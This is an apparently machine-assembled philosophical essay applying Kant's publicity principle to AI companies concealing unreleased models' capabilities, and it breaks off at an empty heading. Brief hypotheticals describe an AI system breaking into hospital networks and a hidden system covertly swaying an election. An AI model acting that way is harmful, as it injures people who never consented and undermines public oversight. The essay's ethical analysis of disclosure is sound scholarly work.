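# Kant's publicity principle as a test for AI developers' concealment of capabilities

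## What Kant's principle says and what AI developers can hide

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed the publicity principle as a test for injustice in the second appendix to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*. Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the policy behind it is incompatible with being made public. He had governments in mind, and most of his examples concern what one state may plan against another.

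A similar question now comes up about companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, train models that they may use internally but do not offer to the public. Outsiders know only in part what these models can do. Kant's principle can help decide whether a company does wrong by hiding how far its internal AI has advanced, but the principle does not forbid all secrets, and "hiding AI" can mean several different things.

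### The formula and the two signs of injustice

Kant derives the principle by setting aside everything in public law that depends on circumstance, such as who governs whom or how wicked people are. He argues that what remains is the form of publicity. Justice is conceivable only as something that everyone can know, and a claim of right draws its force from justice. Every claim of right must therefore be able to withstand being made public, and one can check whether it can by thought alone.

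Kant concludes from this that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", in the translation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005). A maxim is a person's or company's policy of doing a certain thing in certain circumstances for a certain purpose. Kant calls the principle "transcendental". In Kant's *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010), a plain-English version of the essay, Jonathan Bennett explains the word as meaning, roughly, that we must accept the principle because justice would not be possible without it.

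Kant then describes two signs that a maxim is unjust. The first, self-defeat, is that I cannot divulge the maxim without defeating my own purpose, so I must keep it secret if it is to succeed. The second is that I cannot avow it without inevitably arousing everyone's opposition. Kant thinks people's private reasons for opposing one another's plans differ from person to person. If I can foresee, before knowing anything about the particular people, that all of them would resist, the cause must be something that affects them all. The only candidate, he says, is the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone.

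In Kant's examples the two signs usually appear together, because other people's opposition is what wrecks the plan. But a plan can show the first sign without the second. Announcing a surprise party would ruin it, yet nobody would rise up against it. The second sign seems to matter more morally, but Kant says little to defend it. He compares the principle to an axiom, certain but impossible to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fairly criticises him for never explaining why a policy's failure when made public should have any bearing on whether it is just.

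The legal philosopher David Luban, quoted in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations* (Novak, 2025), gives a looser version of the principle for everyday use: could I still get away with this if people knew what I was doing and why?

### How far a verdict reaches

The principle is negative. A maxim that fails the test is unjust, but one that passes may be unjust too. Kant remarks, for example, that someone with decidedly superior power has no need to hide his plans. (At the end of the appendix he adds a second, affirmative principle about maxims that need publicity to succeed.) In this respect the test is weaker than the categorical imperative, Kant's general rule that one should act only on maxims one could will as universal laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, satisfying the categorical imperative is enough to make an action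 permissible, while surviving publicity is only a necessary condition. An AI company whose secrecy policy could survive publicity has therefore answered one objection to the policy, but others may remain.

Kant's principle applies to the maxim, not to each act that falls under it. An examiner can tell the class how she sets and marks the exam without telling them the questions. The publicity is also hypothetical, since the maxim must be one that could be public, but nobody has to publish it. Actual publicity, where people learn of the policy or the fact, is a separate matter. Novak quotes the political theorist Simone Chambers on the oddity of a publicity test that one can carry out in private, even alone. A company's directors could do it in a closed meeting.

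The Kant scholar K. R. Davis, on whom both Novak and the encyclopedia draw, takes the public in Kant's principle to be an ideal one, made up of rational people who look to the general interest. An opinion poll would therefore not settle the result either, since real audiences might be indifferent to an injustice or object to something harmless. For reasons like these, Novak thinks the link between Kant's principle and the modern demand for transparency is much less clear than writers on global governance tend to assume.

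Commentators are less settled on how much of the agent's thinking a maxim includes. Novak describes maxims as the agent's motivations or subjective principles of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, again following Davis, says that the actual motives behind an action need not be fit for disclosure. A maxim must at least include the agent's purpose, because self-defeat means failing to achieve that purpose, and the test can't be applied without one. It can probably leave out motives such as an executive's vanity.

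### Broken promises and a swallowed neighbour

Kant applies the principle first to rebellion, which he condemns, and then to dealings between states. In one case, a state has promised another something, such as aid, subsidies or a province, and later finds that its own survival depends on getting out of the promise. Kant asks whether its ruler may release himself by claiming two roles. He made the promise as sovereign, who answers to nobody in the state, but now excuses himself from it as the state's highest official, who must answer to the state.

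Kant sets the constitutional theory aside and supposes that the ruler announces the policy. Other states would then naturally avoid an alliance with him, or ally themselves with others to resist him. The policy was meant to give him the benefits of making promises while keeping a private way out, but nobody who knew those terms would accept his promises. The maxim is illegitimate because making it public defeats its purpose.

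A state can openly propose a treaty clause that releases either side in case of national ruin, because its partner then knows what it is getting and can ask for something in return. The problem here is that the state hides its reservation from its partner.

In Kant's annexation case, a small state divides the territory of a large one, which needs continuous territory to preserve itself. Kant asks whether the large state may subjugate and absorb the small one. He says the large state cannot let the maxim of doing so become known, because smaller states would unite early against it or other powers would contest the territory. He takes this as a sign that the maxim is wrong, and adds that the wrong may be very great even though the victim is small.

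Publicity defeats these two policies in different ways. The promise-breaker needs other states to keep dealing with him, and they stop when they learn his policy. The annexing state needs only that its neighbours be unprepared, and publicity gives them time to prepare. A company with an undisclosed model could be in either position. It may depend on customers and officials who would stop trusting it if they knew more, or it may be counting on nobody reacting until it is too late to make a difference.

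### Five things an AI developer can hide

To state such a company's maxim, we need to know what the company is keeping secret. The secret could be any of five things, and companies have disclosed some of these while concealing others.

A company can hide that a model exists, or it can reveal the model's existence without releasing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude family of models, did the second on 10 August 2026, when its post *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described the work of an "unreleased research version of Claude".

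Developers can also hide a system's capability level, meaning what it can do. Anthropic disclosed part of this in the same post, reporting that the model had improved a known result about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture on the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of certain points, the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, behave as the hypothesis predicts, and the model raised the figure to 67.2%. This is a striking example of the model's ability, but a company chooses which examples to disclose.

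In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published internal measurements of how well the company's models predict the next piece of text or code in material held back from training. That material was a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. At around 0.76, the models began to resolve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The newspaper adds that developers typically guard such figures as trade secrets. However, a rival who reads them learns roughly how good OpenAI's models are at prediction but not how to build them.

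A score of this kind still leaves much of the capability level unknown to the public, and some of it is unknown to the company too. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear as models reach scores between 0.68 and 0.7, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Although a company can't conceal abilities it hasn't discovered, it can conceal that it hasn't looked for them.

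The third possible secret is how much AI speeds up the company's own research. This differs from the capability level because it affects how quickly that level will change. Two companies with equally good models today may have very different ones a year from now if one of them has handed much of its research to its models. OpenAI has commented on this too, in a footnote summarised by Free Press Journal. It attributed its steep acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation, while acknowledging that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. A developer could publish that much and still conceal the size of the speed-up.

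The remaining things a developer can hide are the methods, which are the techniques and design choices that go into training, and the weights, which are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who copies the weights has the model, but someone who only learns that it can do number theory still can't run it.

These secrets are not fully independent. Disclosing a capability reveals that some model has it, and anyone who has the weights can measure the model's capabilities. But a company can reveal that a model exists, describe its abilities fairly and report how much research it is doing without releasing the methods or the weights. So a good reason for keeping the weights secret does not by itself justify concealing the model's existence. A company that defends "secrecy about our models" is defending several policies at once, and its arguments may support some much better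 than others.

### What is known about the hidden models

The clearest public claim about the size of the gap between what AI companies have and what the public sees comes from the news site Axios. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful than what they've already released publicly". The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. One debate is over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would turn a temporary gap into a lasting one.

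Mills names none of the sources, so a reader can't tell which have worked with the models and which have only heard about them, or how they are split between the two companies. No measurement supports the phrase "far more powerful" either. Still, that is a large number of sources for one story, and the companies' replies, as Mills gives them, neither confirm nor deny the gap. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company may hold back even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

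OpenAI's own numbers also suggest that the unnamed sources are not making the gap up, at least for OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads Pachocki's chart as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and then a further gap to the next internal model. The chart covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and thezvi thinks this misses at least half the picture.

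Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the story by saying that Americans deserve to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called putting off action until next year indefensible, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

The models were not wholly hidden, however. Mills writes that their power is "already on public display" and points to the hundreds of mathematical proofs that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to generate, and to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented using an unreleased research version of Claude. Experts had not yet confirmed the Riemann proof when the mathematician, Levent Alpöge, announced it on 20 November. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026)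 reports that the proof was buried in 17 million lines of computer code and that a prize-giving institute still listed the problem as unsolved hours after the announcement.

Alpöge's announcement also did not say which version of Claude he had used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted at the time. Four days later, Mills reported that it was an unreleased one. Until then, readers could not tell from the announcement whether they could use the model behind this possibly historic result. They also could not judge whether the proof was typical of what the model could do or the best it had ever done.

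## Whether the principle binds a private company

Kant's publicity principle covers only actions that affect other people's rights. Levent Alpöge announced his proof without saying which version of Claude he had used, and many readers would have liked to know, but it doesn't follow that he or Anthropic wronged them. Kant's examples also all concern rulers, peoples and states, so we have to decide whether the principle applies to private companies before using it to test an AI company's secrecy.

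One could hold that the principle binds only public authorities, or that it binds anyone whose conduct affects others' rights. A compromise would bind a company only to the extent that it puts people in grave danger, or gains power over them, without their consent. On the first view, Kant's test would not apply to OpenAI, whatever it concealed.

### Public authorities only

Kant's text gives this view good support. He calls his formula a principle of public law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads it as a test for political maxims, analogous to the categorical imperative for conduct in general. Lipping (2020), in *Kant and the Two Principles of Publicity*, treats publicity as the idea that unites Kant's political writings, including those on enlightenment, revolution and republican government. Zilber (2016), in *Zum Geständnisse zu bringen*, observes that Kant does not obviously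 repeat his two publicity principles anywhere else, and asks what place they could have outside political philosophy.

Another reason for the view doesn't depend on the text. A government claims the right to command people who never agreed to its particular orders, and it backs those orders with force, so those people have a strong claim to be able to know the policy behind the orders. A company with a secret usually commands nobody, and customers who dislike its secrecy can go elsewhere.

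However, Kant's examples don't fit this view well. The rebels he condemns are subjects who hold no public office and plan to use force against their ruler. One can reply that they act together as a people, and Kant does imagine them asking, before they set up a state, whether they would dare to publish a plan to revolt on occasion. The cases between states are harder to reconcile with this view. A ruler who breaks his promise to another state, or takes over a small neighbour, has authority over his own subjects but none over the state he wrongs. So the injustice can't consist in misusing authority over people who must obey him. Similarly, an AI company has no authority over outsiders but may be able to harm them.

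### Anyone who affects others' rights

The formula does not mention who is acting. Suppose a landlord's policy is to keep every tenant's deposit, whatever the state of the flat. He can't announce this because nobody would deal with him on those terms, which is also why Kant's ruler can't announce his policy on promises. It would be odd to condemn the ruler's maxim but spare the landlord's just because the landlord holds no office.

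Kant's idea of right is narrow, so a company's conduct doesn't raise a question of right merely because it affects somebody. As the Kant scholar Georg Geismann explains in *World Peace* (1996), right concerns only how one person's actions limit another person's freedom to act. Wishes, needs and interests don't count by themselves. In Geismann's example, Robinson Crusoe eats a banana. The effect on his companion Friday's wishes depends on what Friday wants, but Friday can no longer do anything with that banana. This raises a question of right, whoever is entitled to the banana. "Affecting a right" therefore has to mean putting a right at stake. If it meant violating one, we would need to know that the conduct was wrong before we could apply the test for whether it is wrong.

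Geismann adds that the content of what one person says to another never by itself hinders the listener's outer freedom. The same is presumably true of what a person leaves unsaid. So when an AI company conceals something, we should look for the affected right in the company's actions (running a model, selling shares, making promises) and in what its silence makes possible.

Some philosophers think a publicity requirement applies to moral rules in general. In *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker defends such a requirement, an idea now associated mainly with John Rawls, who traced it to Kant. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick rejected it because publicising the true principles of right and wrong might do more harm than good. If Hooker is right, company directors need publicly acceptable rules as much as ministers do. But he is discussing the moral rules of a whole society, so his argument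 only indirectly supports testing one firm's policy.

Melissa Zinkin (2016), in *Making the Ideal Real*, goes further and finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep one's maxims secret. She argues against Korsgaard (2012), who worries in *The right to lie* that Kant's ethics, most famously his strictness about telling the truth, seems to leave us powerless against evil. On Zinkin's account, Korsgaard thinks we may sometimes sidestep the moral law when dealing with evil. Zinkin replies that publicity is the way to deal with evil in an imperfect world, and that being open about our maxims makes moral progress possible.

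An AI developer could borrow Korsgaard's argument to defend concealing its models from thieves or ruthless rivals. Zinkin's duty concerns maxims, so the developer would have to be open about its policy, but the duty wouldn't obviously require it to tell thieves or rivals what its models can do. If there is such a duty, it hardly matters whether a company resembles a government, since Zinkin applies "public" and "private" to our relations with other people generally.

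Zinkin's duty is more demanding than Kant's principle, which requires only that a maxim could be public. Someone who habitually humours a touchy colleague can hardly tell him that she does, and it seems excessive to say that she wrongs him by keeping quiet. Kant's principle avoids this result because it applies only where rights are at stake. A company that rejects Zinkin's duty would still have to address Kant's principle.

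### Membership and donor lists

Applying the principle to private associations can seem to give bad results. Kant expects informed people to rise up against injustice, but sometimes those who rise up are themselves unjust, and publicity then endangers a minority that supports an unpopular cause. In the 1950s, Alabama officials trying to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from operating in the state demanded the names and addresses of its members there. The Supreme Court blocked the demand in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). It later applied that ruling to laws on disclosing campaign donors, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that defends donor privacy. Cases like these make the principle look like a poor guide to how private citizens should take part in public life, even if it is a reasonable guide for officials.

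The NAACP had excellent reasons not to publish its membership lists, but these are much weaker reasons against Kant's principle, because a list of names is not a maxim. The NAACP could say openly that it withheld the names from people who would use them for reprisals, without revealing the names themselves. It argued much the same in court.

Even if publicity had wrecked the policy, that would not have shown it was unjust. David Luban suggests that a policy's defeat by publicity is a sign of injustice only if the people who would frustrate the policy have, at least in part, morally justifiable grounds. Officials trying to shut down a civil rights group have no such grounds. Joining the group also doesn't take away anyone's freedom, even if the neighbours hate it.

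Campaign donors are a harder case, because a large donation can buy influence over laws that everyone must obey. Pointing out that the donor is a private person doesn't help much here. A schoolteacher who hides her NAACP membership is protecting herself from people with power over her, while a wealthy donor, or a company with a dangerous AI system, may be hiding power over others.

### Danger and power without consent

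This difference is the main attraction of tying a company's obligations to the danger it creates and the power it gains. García-Marzá, in *Business ethics as applied ethics*, argues that globalisation has given companies a larger role in society, and with it more power and responsibility, so business ethics must be able to question their legitimacy. *Kant Incorporated*, a short book on Kant and corporations, identifies the more specific problem that the people who run a corporation can use its legal powers without the personal liability they would have if they acted for themselves. This threatens what Kant calls innate equality, the principle that the law should give no citizen more rights than another. The book also points out that Kant condemned what early business corporations did overseas, so he clearly thought companies could do wrong, even though none appears in his examples of the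 publicity principle.

Consent also matters. Someone who pays to use a chatbot has chosen to deal with its developer and can stop, but a patient whose hospital loses its records because an AI system broke into the network never had that choice. Her position is closer to that of a subject who can't opt out of the state.

As an account of Kant's formula, though, this view adds conditions that he never states. The landlord's policy is unjust even though it puts nobody in grave danger. Kant also doesn't treat an increase in power as an injury to others. He says that weaker states may not band together to attack a neighbour that has become formidable but hasn't yet harmed them, because announcing such a maxim would only prompt the stronger state to strike first. Asking a company to justify its secrecy is far milder than attacking a state, so this example limits the appeal to power without refuting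 it.

It seems best to say that the principle binds any agent, including a company, whose conduct affects others' rights. Danger and power matter because they are the most likely ways for an AI company to affect the rights of people it has never dealt with. Readers who are convinced that Kant meant only political maxims can still accept this extension because of cases like the landlord's, though they shouldn't credit it to Kant.

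### The rights that hidden AI progress could affect

Concealing a model's capabilities could most clearly affect other people's rights to bodily safety and property. These rights are at stake only if the model could cause serious harm outside the company and there is a realistic way for that to happen. For example, the model might act on outside computer systems, or a thief might copy the weights. Secrecy must also contribute to the harm, perhaps by keeping banks and hospitals from repairing software flaws that the model can exploit. A model that proves theorems on an isolated computer probably doesn't meet these conditions.

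A maxim can be unjust even if the harm it risks never occurs. A strict Kantian might object that such a risk limits nobody's freedom, but Kant speaks of the injustice with which a maxim *threatens* everyone, and the large state's maxim of annexation is unjust before any troops cross the border.

Concealment can also affect rights that come from promises, contracts and disclosure laws, but only if the company's silence breaks a commitment or a legal duty. If it has promised a government to report every model above a certain capability level, and then hides one, it is doing what Kant's promise-breaking ruler does. If it has promised nothing, an investor who wishes he had known sooner has a claim only if the law entitled him to the information. Concealment also affects consent to risk, because an employee who agrees to work near a system without knowing what it can do has not agreed to the risk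 she is actually running.

A third possibility is the right of citizens to govern themselves. Kant held that legislators should pass only laws that the whole people could have agreed to. Hidden AI progress might affect citizens' share in lawmaking if officials were writing laws based on a false picture that the company had created or knowingly kept up. It would certainly do so if the company could use the hidden system to override public decisions, for example by covertly swaying an election. This is the most disputable of the rights, because companies know many things that would interest legislators, and few people think that withholding them is always an attack on democracy. Representative Casar assumed a right of this kind when he said that Americans deserve to hear directly from AI companies' employees, but his remark doesn't establish it.

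Concealing capabilities could also undermine equality before the law, if *Kant Incorporated* is right about the threat corporations pose to it. But this would be so only if the company's directors were imposing dangers for which they would be held personally responsible if they acted alone, and secrecy helped them avoid that responsibility.

A general right to know how advanced a private company's AI is would need a separate argument. Freedom of information laws give citizens access to documents that the state holds, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy even those laws recognise privacy and trade secrets as grounds for refusal. Assuming a wider right against private companies without arguing for it would make every business secret a violation by definition.

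Disappointed interests don't qualify either. A rival who loses customers to a model he didn't expect has lost something he wanted but had no right to. On Kant's narrow conception, the same is true of a translator who loses work, unless a contract or a law requiring notice gives her a claim. Many people will find this harsh. A company can treat people badly without affecting their rights in Kant's sense, and the publicity principle doesn't cover those cases.

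### Lawful secrecy and the threshold question

A soft-drink company that keeps its recipe secret affects nobody's rights. Its customers get the drink they paid for, and its rivals are free to invent their own. But if the recipe includes an allergen that the label leaves out, the secret could kill a customer. Suppose an AI company has an unreleased model that can break into most hospital networks, and runs it with internet access. The patients in those hospitals haven't bought anything from the company or agreed to anything, and the hospitals don't know they need to prepare.

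A company cannot defend its concealment simply by replying that business secrecy is lawful and that every firm has unannounced products. A law that lets a firm keep a design secret does not also permit everything the firm does with the design. Nor is a practice justified because it is common. States in Kant's time commonly broke treaties and absorbed weak neighbours, and he used his principle to condemn both.

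Still, the reply establishes a sensible presumption. Most of what AI companies keep to themselves, such as their training methods or release dates, raises no question of rights on its own, and a critic should have to name the right at stake and explain how the company's conduct affects it. Existing law helps settle whether there is such a right. Rivals, for instance, have no general legal claim to a firm's methods, so ordinary trade secrecy deprives them of nothing they are entitled to.

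The publicity principle applies to an AI company's secrecy about a hidden model if the company's conduct, given what it knows or could readily find out about the model, puts at stake the safety, property, agreements, equal legal standing or self-government of people who have not knowingly consented. The company's policy must then face the test, which it may still pass. Otherwise the principle doesn't apply, even if outsiders would very much like to know the secret.

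## Stating the policy that is to be tested

If the publicity principle applies to a company's secrecy, the next step is to write down the company's maxim, because that is what we imagine making public. This is hard because one act of concealment can fall under a very detailed policy or a very vague one, and how much detail we include can decide whether the maxim passes.

### A police raid and an empty formula

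The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state fighting a local mafia. Suppose the maxim of the police is to raid the mafia's premises on 9 May. If they publish this, the mafiosi will hide that day and the raid will achieve nothing. The maxim fails the publicity test, but nobody would conclude that the raid is unjust. The same goes for a government that won't say where it stores its weapons in peacetime. If maxims had to include details like these, the principle would condemn much ordinary policing and defence.

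Taking out details can fix this, but taking out too many lets a maxim pass the test without revealing what is being concealed. The police can say openly that they raid criminal gangs without warning, and the raids will still work. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical court system that aims to keep the peace but lets people believe it aims at justice, because they accept rulings more readily when they think them just. Publishing that maxim might well make it fail. If "peace" and "justice" are replaced with "one legitimate goal" and "another legitimate goal", the maxim becomes a general permission to mislead people about which legitimate goal one is pursuing, whenever that serves the real goal best. The courts could publish this safely, because nobody would learn who was misleading them or about what. A maxim as vague as "pursue legitimate goals by suitable means" would pass whatever its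 author was hiding.

The encyclopedia, drawing on Luban, concludes that no rule determines how general a maxim should be. Publicity is more likely to defeat a maxim the more specific it is. So the principle will condemn innocent secrets if we write maxims too narrowly and permit wrongful ones if we write them too broadly.

Luban's own example, which *A Two-Level Account of Executive Authority* (Skerker, 2018) reports in three steps, is a little more complicated than this. A police department can't reveal that John Smith is an undercover officer without ending his usefulness. It can reveal that it uses undercover officers. The third policy, keeping all police activities secret, is the most general, but it still fails. A government could not announce it, because the public would oppose giving officials unchecked power.

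The explanation seems to be that a maxim can become more general in two ways. It can become vaguer, so that readers can no longer tell what it permits, which helps it pass. It can also become broader, so that it plainly covers more secrets, which tends to make it fail because more people can see that it threatens them.

### How serious the problem is

Wrongly failing a maxim does less damage than wrongly passing one. When the dated raid fails, we can ask who would frustrate it and why. Gangsters would, to avoid arrest, and they have no morally justifiable grounds, so Luban's condition clears the police. We have no failure to investigate if a vague maxim passes. A company also usually words its own maxim and wants it to pass, so in judging corporate secrecy we should worry more about vagueness than about excessive detail.

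If every policy could pass the test once someone reworded it, the principle would never rule any policy out. That would be a problem even if passing the test does not prove a policy just.

Other tests of maxims face the same complaint. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a survey of ethical principles for AI, mentions the charge that the categorical imperative is too permissive because it allows any action whose maxim everyone could follow. This suggests that the fault isn't peculiar to the publicity principle, though it doesn't solve the problem.

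The problem is also smaller than it seems because a maxim is a policy someone acts on, and not every true description of an act is the agent's policy. To find out whether a detail belongs in the maxim, we can ask whether the agent would have acted differently had the detail been different. If police raided on 9 May but would have been just as willing to raid on 10 May, the date isn't part of their maxim. But if a company hides a model because officials might restrict it, and would stop hiding it if they couldn't, the officials belong in the maxim, and a version that leaves them out misdescribes what the company is doing.

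Kant words his examples at roughly this level. In the annexation case he names no countries and gives no date for the invasion, but he says what the large state wants, what it will do and to whom. He never explains why he chose this level, but later in the same appendix he attacks politicians who word treaties so that they can interpret them to their own advantage. It would be odd to let the same politicians word their maxims that way.

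It is often hard to know what an agent would have done in other circumstances, even for the agent, and two careful people could write different maxims for the same company. If they do, it makes sense to test both and see whether the verdict changes.

### Five descriptions of one silence

A hypothetical developer has an unreleased model called Heron, which has tripled the speed of the company's research. The developer tells nobody outside the company because it wants to widen its lead before rivals or officials can react. The five maxims below each describe this silence, starting with the most specific. A maxim "fails" if publicity would defeat it, which leaves open whether the failure is a sign of injustice.

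| | Maxim | If the developer published it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Until 1 December we will tell nobody that Heron has tripled the speed of our research, so that we can widen our lead before rivals or officials react." | Fails. The announcement gives the secret away. |
| 2 | "When an unreleased model greatly speeds up our research, we will hide this from rivals, officials and the public until our lead is safe, so that none of them can react in time." | Fails. Rivals and officials learn that they can't wait for an announcement, and they act sooner. |
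| 3 | "We say how much our unreleased models speed up our research only when we judge that the time is right." | Probably passes. Some people will press for figures, but the developer can go on refusing. |
| 4 | "We keep commercially sensitive information confidential." | Passes. Few people would be surprised to hear a company say this. |
| 5 | "We pursue legitimate goals by suitable means." | Passes. Nobody learns anything. |

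Maxims 1 and 2 both fail the test and maxim 3 passes, but the first two fail for different reasons. Maxim 1 fails in the same way as the dated raid, because publishing it discloses the fact the developer wants to hide. Maxim 2 discloses nothing about Heron, and a company with no such model could publish it too. It fails for a more interesting reason, which is that people would learn how the developer means to treat them.

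Maxim 2 omits a name, a figure and a date that are in maxim 1, but nobody needs those to judge the policy. Maxim 3 also omits whom the developer is concealing its capabilities from, why it is doing so and when they will find out. Rivals and officials would object to these details, so maxim 3 passes only because it leaves them out.

The developer would do no better with a broader maxim that was still clear. "We never tell anyone anything about our unreleased models" covers far more than maxim 2 and would probably alarm more people, much as a policy of total police secrecy would.

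### Rules for wording the maxim

Heron's case suggests that the maxim should state why the company is keeping the secret, from whom, what those people lose by not knowing, and when the secrecy will end. It should leave out details that matter only to someone who wants to attack or copy the system.

Kant gives no such rules, so these are constructed from later writing on secrecy, mainly Bruno's *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017), a dissertation on what democracies may keep secret. Bruno derives duties of openness and permissions for secrecy from the ideals of representation, liberty and equality rather than by applying Kant's test, and he writes mainly about governments. Still, his limits on secrecy are a good guide to what a maxim of secrecy should mention.

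The stated purpose should be the company's actual aim, not the category it belongs to. The encyclopedia's court system made its maxim pass the test by replacing "peace" with "one legitimate goal". A developer does the same if it writes "protecting our business" when it means "widening our lead before officials react".

The maxim should say who is kept ignorant, because secrecy is usually partial. Bruno suggests, for example, that authorities should receive full reports of people's wealth and publish them only in partly anonymous form. A developer that tells a government agency about Heron in confidence has a different policy from one that tells nobody, but "we keep this confidential" would describe both.

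A maxim can list its victims' losses and still pass the test, so stating them is not unfair. The police can say that unannounced raids deprive suspects of the chance to hide evidence, and most people will approve. Bruno suggests that when even a brief explanation might ruin a tactic, the agency could at least disclose whether the tactic deceives, manipulates or coerces people, and how strong a suspicion it needs before using it, since those facts bear most directly on whether the tactic is justified. A company should count only losses that put a right at stake, such as a hospital's chance to protect its network.

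Bruno thinks that few of the grounds for secrecy last forever, and he cites official policies of publishing records by default after 25 or 30 years. A police raid stops being secret when it begins. A company might keep a capability secret "until our lead is safe", but by then the people who didn't know can do very little about it. If the maxim doesn't say when the secrecy ends, the company can keep the secret permanently without ever admitting that it has decided to.

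Bruno takes the rule about what to leave out from the political theorist Dennis Thompson's idea of "generalization". An institution describes its conduct without the details that require secrecy, but still gives the public a substantive account of what it does. A police chief can explain that her officers stop drivers at unannounced sobriety checkpoints, and that she won't reveal the times and places. Even a policy of refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists can be described this way. An AI developer would leave out details such as the weights, the training methods and the exact steps a model takes to break into a network.

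The maxim should include a fact that is useful to attackers if it is also useful to the people at risk. If a developer's policy is to hide models that can break into hospital networks, the maxim has to include that, because the hospitals would want to know about it. The publicity is hypothetical, so including this doesn't oblige the developer to announce that it has such a model. Bruno also says that an agency's secrecy must not obscure its basic mission or its general way of working. By that standard, "commercially sensitive information" is too vague, since it could refer to a price list or to Heron.

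These rules give sensible results in the encyclopedia's cases. The police could publish a policy of keeping each raid on a suspected gang secret until it happens, so that they can seize evidence the suspects would otherwise destroy. The court system would have to state that it aims at peace while indefinitely letting litigants believe they are getting justice. Litigants who read this would have less reason to accept its rulings. For Heron, the rules select maxim 2 with the addition that officials and the public lose the chance to respond while a response could still make a difference.

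Even with good wording, some permissible secrets will fail the test. Skerker objects to Luban that some legitimate security tactics stop working once people know that anyone uses them. He also describes a country that buys chemical-resistant suits for all its troops and so reveals that it has discovered an enemy's secret chemical weapons programme. If a well-worded maxim for keeping such things secret fails, it fails because of the policy itself and not because of a stray name or date, so we can usefully ask whether the people who would frustrate the policy have justifiable grounds.

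### Two motives in one sentence

The rules assume that a company has one purpose, but companies often give several. A well-known early example is OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons for withholding details. It did not disclose the model's architecture or size, the hardware and computing power used to train it, how OpenAI assembled the training data, or the training method.

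OpenAI was fairly open about what GPT-4 could do. It published results from dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10%. It also listed weaknesses, such as making up facts. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, reporting strengths and weaknesses together influenced later releases and the wider industry. So OpenAI was mainly hiding its methods, not the model's capability level. The technology news site Silicon Republic reported at the time that the company still met a wave of online criticism.

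Competition and safety are separate reasons for secrecy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists them separately, noting that transparency may reveal vulnerabilities and may also compromise a company's competitive advantage. If we put both into one maxim, the more respectable reason can seem to justify secrecy that only the other explains. Suppose a school refuses to publish any exam results, citing its pupils' privacy and its own reputation. Privacy is a reason to remove the pupils' names, but only concern for its reputation explains why the school hides the average mark.

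It is better to write one maxim for each motive. OpenAI's competitive maxim was roughly to withhold how it built GPT-4 from everyone except chosen advisers so that rivals couldn't copy the model, even though other researchers would lose the chance to check the work and build on it. Its safety maxim was to withhold the same information from the same people so that nobody could use it to build a dangerous system.

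Both maxims seem able to survive publicity. OpenAI announced both reasons and still kept the details to itself. Knowing that OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 copied doesn't help a rival copy it. Critics objected online, but they didn't defeat the policy, and a burst of criticism is not the universal opposition Kant had in mind.

But the two motives don't support all the same secrets. Safety is a plausible reason for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding the amount of training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of an index of AI developers' transparency, gave GPT-4 a zero for disclosing this amount, although a figure rounded to one significant digit would have been precise enough. An attacker could probably do little with a number that rough, while a competitor might learn something from it. OpenAI could answer that whatever helps competitors also speeds up a dangerous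 race. That may be right, but then the maxim should include the purpose of slowing other developers down for the sake of safety.

We can also ask what the company would have done without one of its reasons. If OpenAI would have withheld the details for competitive reasons alone, then the competitive maxim is a policy it acts on, and that maxim has to pass the publicity test on its own. If neither reason would have been enough without the other, the maxim has to include both. Outsiders often can't tell which of these is true, but they can still test each motive.

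By the working rules, OpenAI's explanation was better than many. It stated the purposes of the secrecy and acknowledged a loss, the "scientific value of further transparency". The company also planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against that value. But it didn't say when the secrecy would end, so other researchers couldn't tell whether they would see the details in a year or never.

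## Working out whether publicity would defeat the policy

The developer of the hypothetical Heron wants to widen its lead before rivals or officials can react, and publishing that policy would seem to ruin its chances. To be certain, we have to know who would learn of the policy, what they would do about it, and whether the developer would then fail in its purpose or only find it harder to achieve. Even if it would fail, we need a reason to think that the failure counts against the policy morally.

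### What "public" means

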